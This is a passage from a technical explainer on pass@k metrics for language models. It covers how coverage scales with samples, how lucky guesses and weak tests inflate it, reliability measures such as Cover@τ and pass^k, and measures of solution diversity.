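| *DiscoverPhysics* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% (k = 5) |
| *DiscoverPhysics* | GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% (k = 5) |
| *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44% (k = 20) |
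| *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40% (k = 20) |

With four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solves 32% of the tasks in *Multi-step SWE*. It would solve 56% if its success rate were 0.185 on every task. Claude Fable 5.1 is nearly as accurate with one attempt but gains much less from three more, because its successes fall on fewer tasks. Gemini 4 Argon overtakes it at k = 4, but the lead is two of the benchmark's 69 tasks.

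Newer models have already outperformed the ones listed in the table for *Benchmarks in Leipzig*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 91 of the 100 questions. Much of Claude Opus 4.7's coverage came from 19 questions that it solved in at most three of its 20 runs.

Among the lowest-scoring models on *DiscoverPhysics*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's coverage rises almost in a straight line, from 1.8% with one sample to 9.1% with five, as it would if the model had solved no problem more than once. Coverage for Claude Haiku 4.5 and several open models stays at zero for every k.

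### How exponential curves average to a power law

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each of 128 MATH problems separately, using logs from the Pythia models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over the problems followed a power law. The power law comes from the spread of success rates across problems, and in particular from how many problems have a rate close to zero.

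Suppose a benchmark has two problems, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01. After ten samples, the chance of failure is 0.001 on the first and 0.90 on the second. Nearly all the remaining failure comes from the second problem, so the average failure rate falls by only about 1% with each further sample. If we add a third problem with a success rate of 0.0001, it will account for most of the remaining failure after several hundred samples. The average failure rate falls more and more slowly because the problems that are still unsolved are increasingly hard.

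On a benchmark with many problems, the share still unsolved after k samples is roughly the share with a per-sample success rate below 1/k. A problem with a success rate of 10/k has almost certainly been solved by then, and one with a rate of 0.1/k probably has not. Drawing ten times as many samples lowers the threshold tenfold. If half of the problems below the old threshold are also below the new one, about half of the unsolved problems will remain unsolved.

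To make this exact, suppose that the density of success rates near zero is Cp^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. (This b is positive, unlike the one in the fitted formula.) For large k, only small values of p matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The average failure is then the integral of e^(−kp) Cp^(b−1) over p. Substituting z = kp, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, takes k outside the integral:

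1 − pass@k ≈ Ck^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = CΓ(b)k^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) depends only on b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for −log(pass@k), which is nearly equal to 1 − pass@k when coverage is high. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if −log(pass@k) falls as k^(−b), then the density is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero.

The exponent b determines how many more samples are needed to reduce failures. Bay and Yearick point out that halving the failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples. With b = 1, the density is level near zero and twice as many samples are enough. With b = 0.5, problems pile up near zero and four times as many are needed. With b = 0.1, it takes about a thousand times as many.

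There is no power law if very few problems have p near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that when the density vanishes fast enough as p approaches zero, failure falls faster than any power of k. A real benchmark also has a finite number of problems. Once k is large enough that the hardest problem accounts for most of the failure, average failure falls exponentially, unless the model can never solve that problem. So on a real benchmark the power law can describe only a middle range of k.

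The rule of thumb also explains why many of the Llama and Gemma curves look like straight lines when k is on a logarithmic axis. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in k adds about the same number of newly solved problems. This happens when about as many problems have success rates between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1.

It is less clear why success rates are distributed this way. Schaeffer and colleagues guess that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to publish a curve that follows a neat law. Neither guess has much evidence yet.

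The pass@k curve depends only on the success rates, so by the theorem, a change in its exponent means the number of problems that are very hard for the model has changed. *Don't Let Gains FADE* defines diversity as how fast pass@k increases with k, but that rate doesn't measure whether the model's solutions differ.

### A worked example

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe success rates, because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters, α and β. With both set to 0.5, the density is high near 0 and near 1 and low in between, so most problems are either easy or hard. Bay and Yearick give the formulas. The mean accuracy is α/(α + β) = 0.5, and the intraclass correlation between samples is 1/(α + β + 1) = 0.5. The probability that all k samples fail is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For this example it simplifies to a product:

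1 − pass@k = 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × (2k − 1)/(2k).

The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has a success rate of exactly 0.5.

| k | Every problem at p = 0.5 | Success rates from Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.824 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next sample fails on a problem where all the earlier ones failed. The first sample succeeds half the time. After ten failures, the eleventh sample succeeds only one time in 22, because a problem that ten samples failed to solve is probably hard. On the other benchmark, the eleventh sample still succeeds half the time after ten failures.

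For large k, the failure probability is close to 0.56/√k, which is the power law with b = 0.5. The rule of thumb is also fairly accurate here, since about 6.4% of the success rates are below 0.01 and 5.6% of the problems are unsolved after 100 samples.

Coverage rises slowly because some problems have success rates near zero, not because the correlation is 0.5. If half the problems had a success rate of 0.146 and the other half 0.854, the mean and the correlation would be the same, but coverage would be above 0.999999 at k = 100.

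### Plateaus and problems that are never solved

If a model has a success rate of exactly zero on some share of the problems, coverage levels off at one minus that share, however many samples the model generates. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues give a simple case where half the problems have a success rate of 0.3 and the other half are impossible. Coverage is 0.49 after ten samples and never exceeds 0.5.

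A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, and Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every sequence a non-zero probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. Sampling settings, however, can make the success rate on a problem exactly zero. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens at each step and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so the model could never produce a program that needed an excluded token or more space.

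A model can also score zero on a problem because the benchmark is flawed. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems within 10,000 samples, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. Brown and colleagues ran CodeContests' own correct solutions through its tests, and at least one solution failed on 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a task that no system had solved in the benchmark's first version. After the benchmark's makers added a missing detail to the instructions, all five systems they tested solved it.

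A finite run of samples can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one, since n failures rule out only rates above roughly 3/n. Very small rates arise easily when a solution takes several steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole solution is right 0.24% of the time. This is well below 2.3%, the limit that 128 failures can establish and the rate below which they treat a problem as beyond a model's ability. The model would fail all 128 samples about 73% of the time, but with 1,000 samples it would have a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once. "Beyond the model's ability" is therefore too strong a description, though it may be fair for someone who can draw only 128 samples.

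The direct way to test a plateau is to draw more samples. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported such a test with GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI took ten problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in 32 runs and ran it 100 more times on each, but it solved none of them. This is good evidence that another hundred samples would add little for that model, but weaker evidence about thousands of samples. The 1,000 failures are still compatible with an average success rate of 0.003 per sample. If all ten problems had that rate, 1,000 samples per problem would probably solve nine or ten of them.

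The same caution applies to newer results. *Multi-step SWE* tested nine models on 69 tasks and found 38 that no model solved. Each model had four runs per task, and 36 failed attempts at a task are still consistent with an average success rate of up to about 8%.

### Forecasting coverage from few samples

Drawing 10,000 samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict coverage at large k from a much smaller run. They usually fit a power law to coverage at small k and extrapolate. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the values at different k come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and that some values are noisier than others. The power law may also hold only at values of k beyond those in the small run. On real data, this method often predicted coverage above 100%.

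Schaeffer and colleagues had already tried deriving the exponent from a distribution fitted to the success rates. On simulated data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from a fitted line. But their method sorts the observed rates into bins, and Kazdan and colleagues found that this puts too much weight near zero, which makes the coverage forecasts too low.

Kazdan and colleagues propose a replacement that works directly with the counts. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution and that the number of successes on each problem is binomial given its rate, so the counts follow a beta-binomial distribution. The method finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted beta distribution. It therefore treats no successes in five attempts as evidence that a problem has a low success rate, but not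 that the problem is impossible.

The method also gives each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems soon collect a success or two and lose priority, so most of the budget goes to the hard ones. This makes sense because pass@1,000 is practically 1 whether a problem's success rate is 0.25 or 0.75, but it differs greatly between success rates of 0.001 and 0.0001.

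They tested the methods in a simulation with 64 problems, a total of 256 samples and a forecast for k = 1,000.

| Method | Mean squared error, equal samples per problem | Mean squared error, adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.000017 | 0.000006 |
| Older fit with bins | 0.030204 | 0.002609 |

The root mean squared error falls from 17 percentage points with the older method to about 0.2 points with both changes. The new fit alone brings it down to 0.4 points, so the adaptive budget contributes little in this simulation. The simulation also favours the new fit, because the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution. On real logs, the mean squared error for some models was less than a tenth of that from the other methods, but Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of the adaptive budget. The adaptive budget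 should help most when a benchmark has many easy problems and a few very hard ones, or when half the problems are impossible, as in their example. In that example, equal sampling makes the forecast too high because the fit cannot distinguish impossible problems from hard ones.

Every such forecast depends on the assumed distribution. With one sample per problem, for example, we learn only the mean accuracy. That is 0.5 both for the algebra-only model described earlier and for a model with a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, though only the second gains from more samples. Adding more problems won't distinguish the two models. Singh and Singh prove more generally that n samples per problem determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, which are not enough to determine pass@k for k above n, except in special cases.

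In an analysis of the 10,000-sample logs for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, 16 samples per problem would be compatible with any coverage from 92.5% to 99.997% at k = 1,000, even with an unlimited number of problems of the same kind. With 64 samples per problem, the range would narrow to between 96.8% and 96.9%. A real run of 128 problems would leave more uncertainty because the counts would be noisy.

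The beta-binomial forecast can be inaccurate even with 64 samples per problem. On MATH, it predicted a 4.3% failure rate for the same model at k = 1,000, compared with about 3.0% estimated from the full log. On GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, about 200 times too low. One of the 127 GSM8K problems had a success rate of 0.0013, and all the others were above 0.2. A smooth distribution fitted to so many easy problems has almost no weight near zero, so the forecast missed the one problem that accounted for nearly all the failures. The resulting error in coverage is only 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to matter much when comparing models, but it greatly affects estimates of how quickly the last failures disappear.

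## Lucky guesses and solutions found only rarely

A problem that a model solves once in a thousand samples adds almost nothing to pass@1, but its pass@1,000 is 0.63 and its pass@10,000 is above 0.9999. Pass@k approaches 1 for any problem with a success rate p above zero, so as k grows, coverage approaches the share of problems with nonzero p. Coverage at very large k is weak evidence of ability, since a small p can come from a sound method that the model occasionally finds or from occasional correct guesses.

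### How much guessing alone can solve

Random guessing raises coverage quickly when there are few possible answers. A random pick from m equally likely answers is right with probability 1/m, so its pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. In *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined probability problems from the OMEGA mathematics benchmark whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 100 random guesses per problem among those values, coverage would reach 97%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% with 8,192 samples, which Dragoi and colleagues attributed to the small number of possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would cover about 64% of AIME problems at k = 1,024.

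Guessing works even better when some answers are more common than others. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 128 MATH problems for which Brown and colleagues had published samples. Its baseline ranks the answers in MATH's training set by frequency (starting with 2, 1, 3, 6, 5) and submits the top k without using the problem text. With 1,000 guesses it solves 73% of the problems, while Pythia-160M solved 57% with 10,000 samples. Guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on does about as well until k is roughly 100, when the training-set list starts to do better because it includes common fractions and negative numbers.

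To measure what a model adds to guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale its coverage at each k:

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − guesser's coverage) / (1 − guesser's coverage).

Normalised coverage is 0 for a model that does no better than the guesser and 1 for a model that solves every problem. All eight Pythia models scored below 0. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's coverage of 97% at k = 1,000 gives a normalised coverage of 0.24/0.27, or about 0.89.

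Most of that advantage came from very few samples. Ten samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct followed by 990 guesses from the list solved 91% of the problems. Using the model for all 1,000 tries added only six points, or about eight problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mixture and pure sampling both solved 83% at k = 100, but at k = 1,000 the mixture solved 87% and pure sampling 94%. Yona and colleagues suspect that a model either can solve a problem or can't do much better than an informed guess. The six or seven points gained from the extra samples suggest this is a little too strong, unless they also came from luck.

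The comparison favours the guesser in one respect, because its k answers are all different while a model's samples often repeat. The guesser also shows why coverage is a poor guide to diversity, because its coverage rises steeply even though it produces only answers and no solutions.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the guesser overtook all four Gemini and Gemma 2 models at large k. One type of question in that set has only 52 different answers in the training data.

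### Right answers with wrong reasoning

If weak models often guess, their correct answers should come with bad reasoning. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions by Pythia-12B that ended in the right answer and found the reasoning wrong in nine. In one of the nine, the problem asks how far one of two cyclists riding towards each other has gone when they meet. The model derives 10 = 4x, concludes that x = 5, and is marked correct because the answer is 5 miles.

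With only ten solutions, the 95% interval for the share with wrong reasoning is wide, from about 56% to nearly 100%. The result also applies to only one weak model on one benchmark. When Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems, more than 90% had valid reasoning.

Lucky answers make up a larger share of the successes on problems that a model rarely solves. Let α be the probability that a sample is genuinely correct, and let ε be the probability that a wrong one passes the verifier anyway. A sample then passes with probability α + (1 − α)ε, and the share of passes that are false is

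(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε].

With ε = 0.01, about 1% of passes are false when α is 0.5, 50% when α is 0.01, and 91% when α is 0.001. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mining or Synthesis?* by grouping mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both a pass and a failure. Human experts then judged a sample of the passing solutions.

| Attempts needed | False passes, human experts | False passes, DS-R1-Qwen-32B | False passes, Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
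|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

These budgets are far smaller than the thousands of samples behind some coverage curves. If the trend continues, most of the successes that appear only at very large k could be false. Judgments from the two language models used as judges showed the same trend but identified at most about half as many false passes as the experts did.

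One remedy is to count a sample as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, call the resulting measure CoT-Pass@K, after the "chain of thought" that a model writes before its answer. The estimator is the usual one, except that it counts only the d of the n samples that have both the right answer and valid reasoning, which gives 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).

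Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve the problems within a few tries, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

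There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning, and they checked some of its verdicts themselves. The chance that the judge wrongly accepts at least one solution grows with k, just as the chance of a lucky answer does. Suppose a tenth of the samples on a problem reach the right answer by luck and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of those. Then CoT-Pass@K at k = 1,024 is 0.99, even if the model never reasons correctly. The judge checked each solution several times, and under the strictest rule a solution counted only if it passed every time. The trained model still scored highly under that rule, but repeated checks don't help when a judge makes the same mistake each time.

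### Setting a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues reduce the effect of lucky guesses by requiring a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Cover@0.2, for example, is the share of problems that the model gets right in at least 20% of its attempts.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For a single problem, the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so

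1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, with τ running from 0 to p.

A threshold τ contributes to this integral only if the problem's success rate reaches it. Averaging over the benchmark therefore multiplies the weight at each τ by the share of problems that reach it, which is Cover@τ:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) are the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution, which has mean 1/(k + 1). At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight concentrates on thresholds near zero. At k = 10, 65% of it lies below τ = 0.1. At k = 100, 63% lies below 0.01 and 99.4% below 0.05, so pass@100 is almost the same for a problem that the model solves a tenth of the time as for one that it always solves.

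In the benchmark with two approaches described earlier, the model that chooses between algebra and geometry anew for each sample has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem. Its Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 above that. The algebra-only model has a Cover@τ of 0.5 at every threshold above zero. The area under each curve is 0.5, which equals both models' pass@1. The first model has the higher pass@k for every k above 1, but the algebra-only model is better for someone who needs a success rate of 0.8.

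If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is also at least as high for every k, but this example shows that the converse is false. Dragoi and colleagues conclude that Cover@τ is more informative than pass@k, which is true when pass@k is reported for any single k. The full pass@k curve, known exactly for every k, would determine the distribution of success rates and therefore Cover@τ, but nobody can tell how reliable a model is just by looking at that curve.

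Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods and tested it on five OMEGA tasks, using problems that differed systematically from the training problems.

| Training method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
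| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

KL-Cov, which is designed to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform during training, ranks first at both τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. GSPO rises from fifth at the lower threshold to second at the higher one, and GRPO falls from a tie for second to fourth. The original model solves only about one in fourteen of its Cover@0.2 problems reliably enough to count at τ = 0.8. On the probability problems alone, its pass@k at large k was well above that of every trained version. Its Cover@τ was similarly strong at thresholds below 0.01 but had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

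Cover@τ does not check the reasoning either, so τ has to be higher than the success rate of guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing has a success rate of 0.25, so it gets a perfect Cover@0.2.

Cover@τ is also harder to estimate than pass@k. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, point out that with k samples, one correct sample is enough for the observed success rate to reach any threshold of 1/k or less. At those thresholds, estimated Cover@τ counts the same event as pass@k, including lucky guesses. With 16 samples, a threshold of 0.1 requires two correct samples, and a problem with a true success rate of 0.05 still has a 19% chance of getting them.

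This noise can look like diversity. Cakiroglu and colleagues, who call Cover@τ "coverage", trained the same model five times with different random seeds and tested each version on 240 geometry problems. Picking the version with the highest observed success rate on each problem raised estimated Cover@0.1 by 11.3 points over the best single version, which seemed to show that the versions had learned to solve different problems. But the average gain was still 9.6 points when they shuffled the results among the versions within each problem. With 64 new samples per version instead of 16, the apparent gain fell to 5.8 points.

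### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Users who need every attempt to succeed can use pass^k, which for a single problem is p^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the measure to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to customers. With c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes.

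Pass^k is also a weighted average of Cover@τ, by the same argument, but its weights are kτ^(k−1), the mirror image of those for pass@k. At k = 20, pass@k puts 88% of its weight on thresholds below 0.1, while pass^k puts 88% on thresholds above 0.9. A task with a 95% success rate has a pass^20 of only 0.36.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. A run succeeds only if it leaves the right records in the database and makes no unwanted changes. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) and 10.9% in all 20 runs (pass^20), and 51.7% of its runs succeeded (pass@1). Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs, and 66.5% of its runs succeeded. About 71% of Claude Opus 5's successful runs were therefore on tasks that it completed every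 time, compared with about 21% for Qwen3.8-27B.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on random exploration. The size of the gap needs careful interpretation, though, because at k = 20 the two measures differ by at least 0.18 for any success rate between 0.01 and 0.99.

For tasks like these, a high pass@20 is of little use. The benchmark resets the database before each run, but a company can't always undo a refund to the wrong customer. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a user would have trouble telling which of twenty attempts had worked.

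### When one success is enough

A rare success can still be valuable if a verifier recognises it reliably. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof. A user can keep sampling until one proof passes, and that proof is valid even if the model needed 10,000 attempts to find it. With a success rate of 0.001, the search takes 1,000 samples on average. If the checker wrongly rejects some valid proofs, for example because it runs out of time, the search takes longer but its result is still sound.

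Someone has to know the answer to write an answer key, so the user learns nothing new when repeated sampling finds a match. A formal proof is almost impossible to guess, because there is no short list of common proofs to try. Rising coverage on MiniF2F-MATH, where Lean checks the proofs, therefore means the model has proved more of the formal statements. Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement correctly translates the original problem, so people still need to do that.

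Pass@k at large k is therefore a reasonable measure of what a search can find when the verifier is sound and sampling takes little compute. It is a weaker measure of what the model could learn to do consistently. Milletarì and Kundu note that pass@k neither predicts nor limits a model's performance after further training.

### How weak tests inflate coverage

Most programming benchmarks use unit tests, which can accept wrong programs. If wrong programs pass with probability ε, a model that never writes a correct one still has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.05, pass@k is 0.40 at k = 10 and 0.99 at k = 100.

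*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured ε on a random sample of 300 programming problems. On average, 8.27% of the incorrect solutions to a problem passed all its tests, and the rate was above 5% on 81 problems. A model that wrote only incorrect solutions of the same kind would therefore have a coverage of about 27% or more at k = 100. Adding generated tests cut the average to 2.11% and left 27 problems above 5%. But on 134 of the 257 problems that received generated tests, those tests rejected some solutions already verified as correct. Some of these rejections exposed real mistakes, and others came from tests that were too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

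Weak tests also inflate the scores of recent coding agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write stronger tests and rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

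Some rejected patches may be correct, since the new tests might demand details of the official fix that the task didn't require. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected or removed them before calculating these results. Excluding those 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15% of all the patches.

Other audits give a wider range. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Running all the tests written by the projects' developers showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. Generated tests showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the official fix. Reviewers examined 77 of these, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The 7.8% is therefore better seen as a minimum, and the true rate depends largely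 on how many of the undecided patches are wrong.

These audits mostly concern agents that submitted one patch per task. The inflation is probably worse for coverage at large k, because problems that need more attempts tend to be harder and so more prone to false passes, as Stroebl and colleagues note. They also found that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, mainly because some problems had poor tests. Weak tests can therefore make a weak model's coverage look closer to a strong model's than it is.

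## Counting different correct solutions

Pass@k only checks whether at least one of k samples is correct, so a thousand copies of one correct solution score the same as a thousand different ones. To measure how much correct samples differ, we need a rule for when two of them are the same solution. A solution mode is a set of correct samples that the rule treats as one solution.

### Distinct@k and pairwise diversity

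Let p be the success rate on a problem, and let q_c be the share of correct samples that fall in mode c. A single sample lands in mode c with probability pq_c, so k independent samples all miss that mode with probability (1 − pq_c)^k. Adding up the chances of finding each mode gives the expected number of different correct solutions:

distinct@k = Σ_c [1 − (1 − pq_c)^k].

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, pair this measure with pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct samples belong to different modes. Both belong to mode c with probability q_c², and so

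PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c².

Ecologists use the same formula, the Gini–Simpson index, for the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to different species. PCMD is 0 when all correct samples are the same solution, and 1 − 1/m when m modes are equally common. The effective number of modes is 1/(1 − PCMD), which equals m when the modes are equally common.

Suppose a problem has six modes and a model solves it with a success rate of 0.9. If the modes are equally common, each sample has a 0.15 chance of landing in any given mode, so eight samples find 6 × (1 − 0.85^8) = 4.4 different solutions on average. A second model has the same success rate, but one mode has 95% of its correct samples and the other five have 1% each. Eight samples from this model almost always find the common mode but have only a 7% chance of finding each rare one. The table adds a third model, which spreads its correct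 answers equally but has a success rate of 0.1.

| Success rate and modes | pass@8 | distinct@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, six equal modes | 1.00 | 4.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.9, one mode with a 95% share | 1.00 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.1, six equal modes | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

Pass@8 is nearly the same for the first two models. Distinct@8 separates them, but it also rises with accuracy. The third model has a lower distinct@8 than the concentrated model because it rarely solves the problem. PCMD does not depend on p, so it is the same for the first and third models.

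The two measures can also move in opposite directions on real models. When d'Aliberti and colleagues turned off the reasoning that Grok 4.3 does before answering, its pass@8 fell from 100% to 86.5% and distinct@8 fell from 1.70 to 1.50, but PCMD rose from 0.154 to 0.364. The model found fewer solutions overall, but its correct answers varied more.

PCMD has the opposite weakness, in that rare modes barely affect it. If the remaining 5% in the second row were split among 500 modes instead of five, a thousand samples would find about 44 different solutions instead of six, but PCMD would still be 0.10.

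### Estimating the two measures

Distinct@k has an unbiased estimator of the same kind as pass@k. If n_c of the n samples are correct and in mode c, the estimate is

Σ_c [1 − C(n − n_c, k) / C(n, k)],

where each term is the share of groups of k samples that contain mode c. For PCMD, we compare every pair of correct samples and take the share that differ. Suppose seven of eight samples are correct, with five in one mode and one in each of two others. Ten of the 21 pairs match, so the estimate is 11/21, or 0.52. Putting the observed shares into the formula gives only 0.45, because that also compares each sample with itself.

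PCMD compares pairs of correct samples, so it is undefined for a problem with fewer than two. It should not be recorded as zero, because one correct answer is no evidence that a second would match it. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight samples have only a 6% chance of including at least two correct ones. Average PCMD therefore mostly describes problems the model solves fairly often. Training can also change which problems have two correct samples, and d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of a change in the average. They compare a model before and after training only when at least 20 problems qualify in both cases.

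### ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark with five domains, to measure modes without a human or model judge. Its verifier both checks an answer and identifies its mode. The last column of the table gives the average number of known modes per problem at the easiest of five difficulty levels.

| Domain | Task | What identifies a mode | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Complete a colouring in which no two joined points match | The colours chosen | 6.3 |
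| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The sequence of equations along the way | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that satisfy dietary limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

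In one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. The answers 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 are different modes, but 6 + 3 + 9 is the same mode as the first. In one Python problem, a program must return a divisor other than 1 and the number itself for each of the inputs 18, 82, 91 and 93. The number 18 has four such divisors and the others have two each, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. Programs that return the same four divisors count as the same mode, even if their code differs.

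The researchers tested seven hosted models, which run on their providers' servers, and models from four open-weight families: SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and OLMo-2. They drew eight answers from each hosted model to each of 128 problems per domain and level. In the table, pass@8 and distinct@8 are Level 3 averages over the four domains other than Python. PCMD is an average over the 13 combinations of domain and level, from Levels 1 to 3, in which every hosted model had enough correct answers.

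| Model | pass@8 | distinct@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.6% | 1.75 | 0.320 |
| Kimi K3 | 100.0% | 1.79 | 0.302 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 1.62 | 0.264 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 1.68 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.4% | 1.54 | 0.226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.8% | 1.56 | 0.215 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.8% | 1.35 | 0.142 |

These models all solve nearly every problem, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's PCMD is more than twice Claude Opus 5's. Much weaker models can be more varied. The most diverse model with under two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57, though it solved only 27% of its problems.

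All 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the Level 3 graph problems were correct, but eight answers to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time. They would have matched about 19% of the time if each valid colouring had been equally likely.

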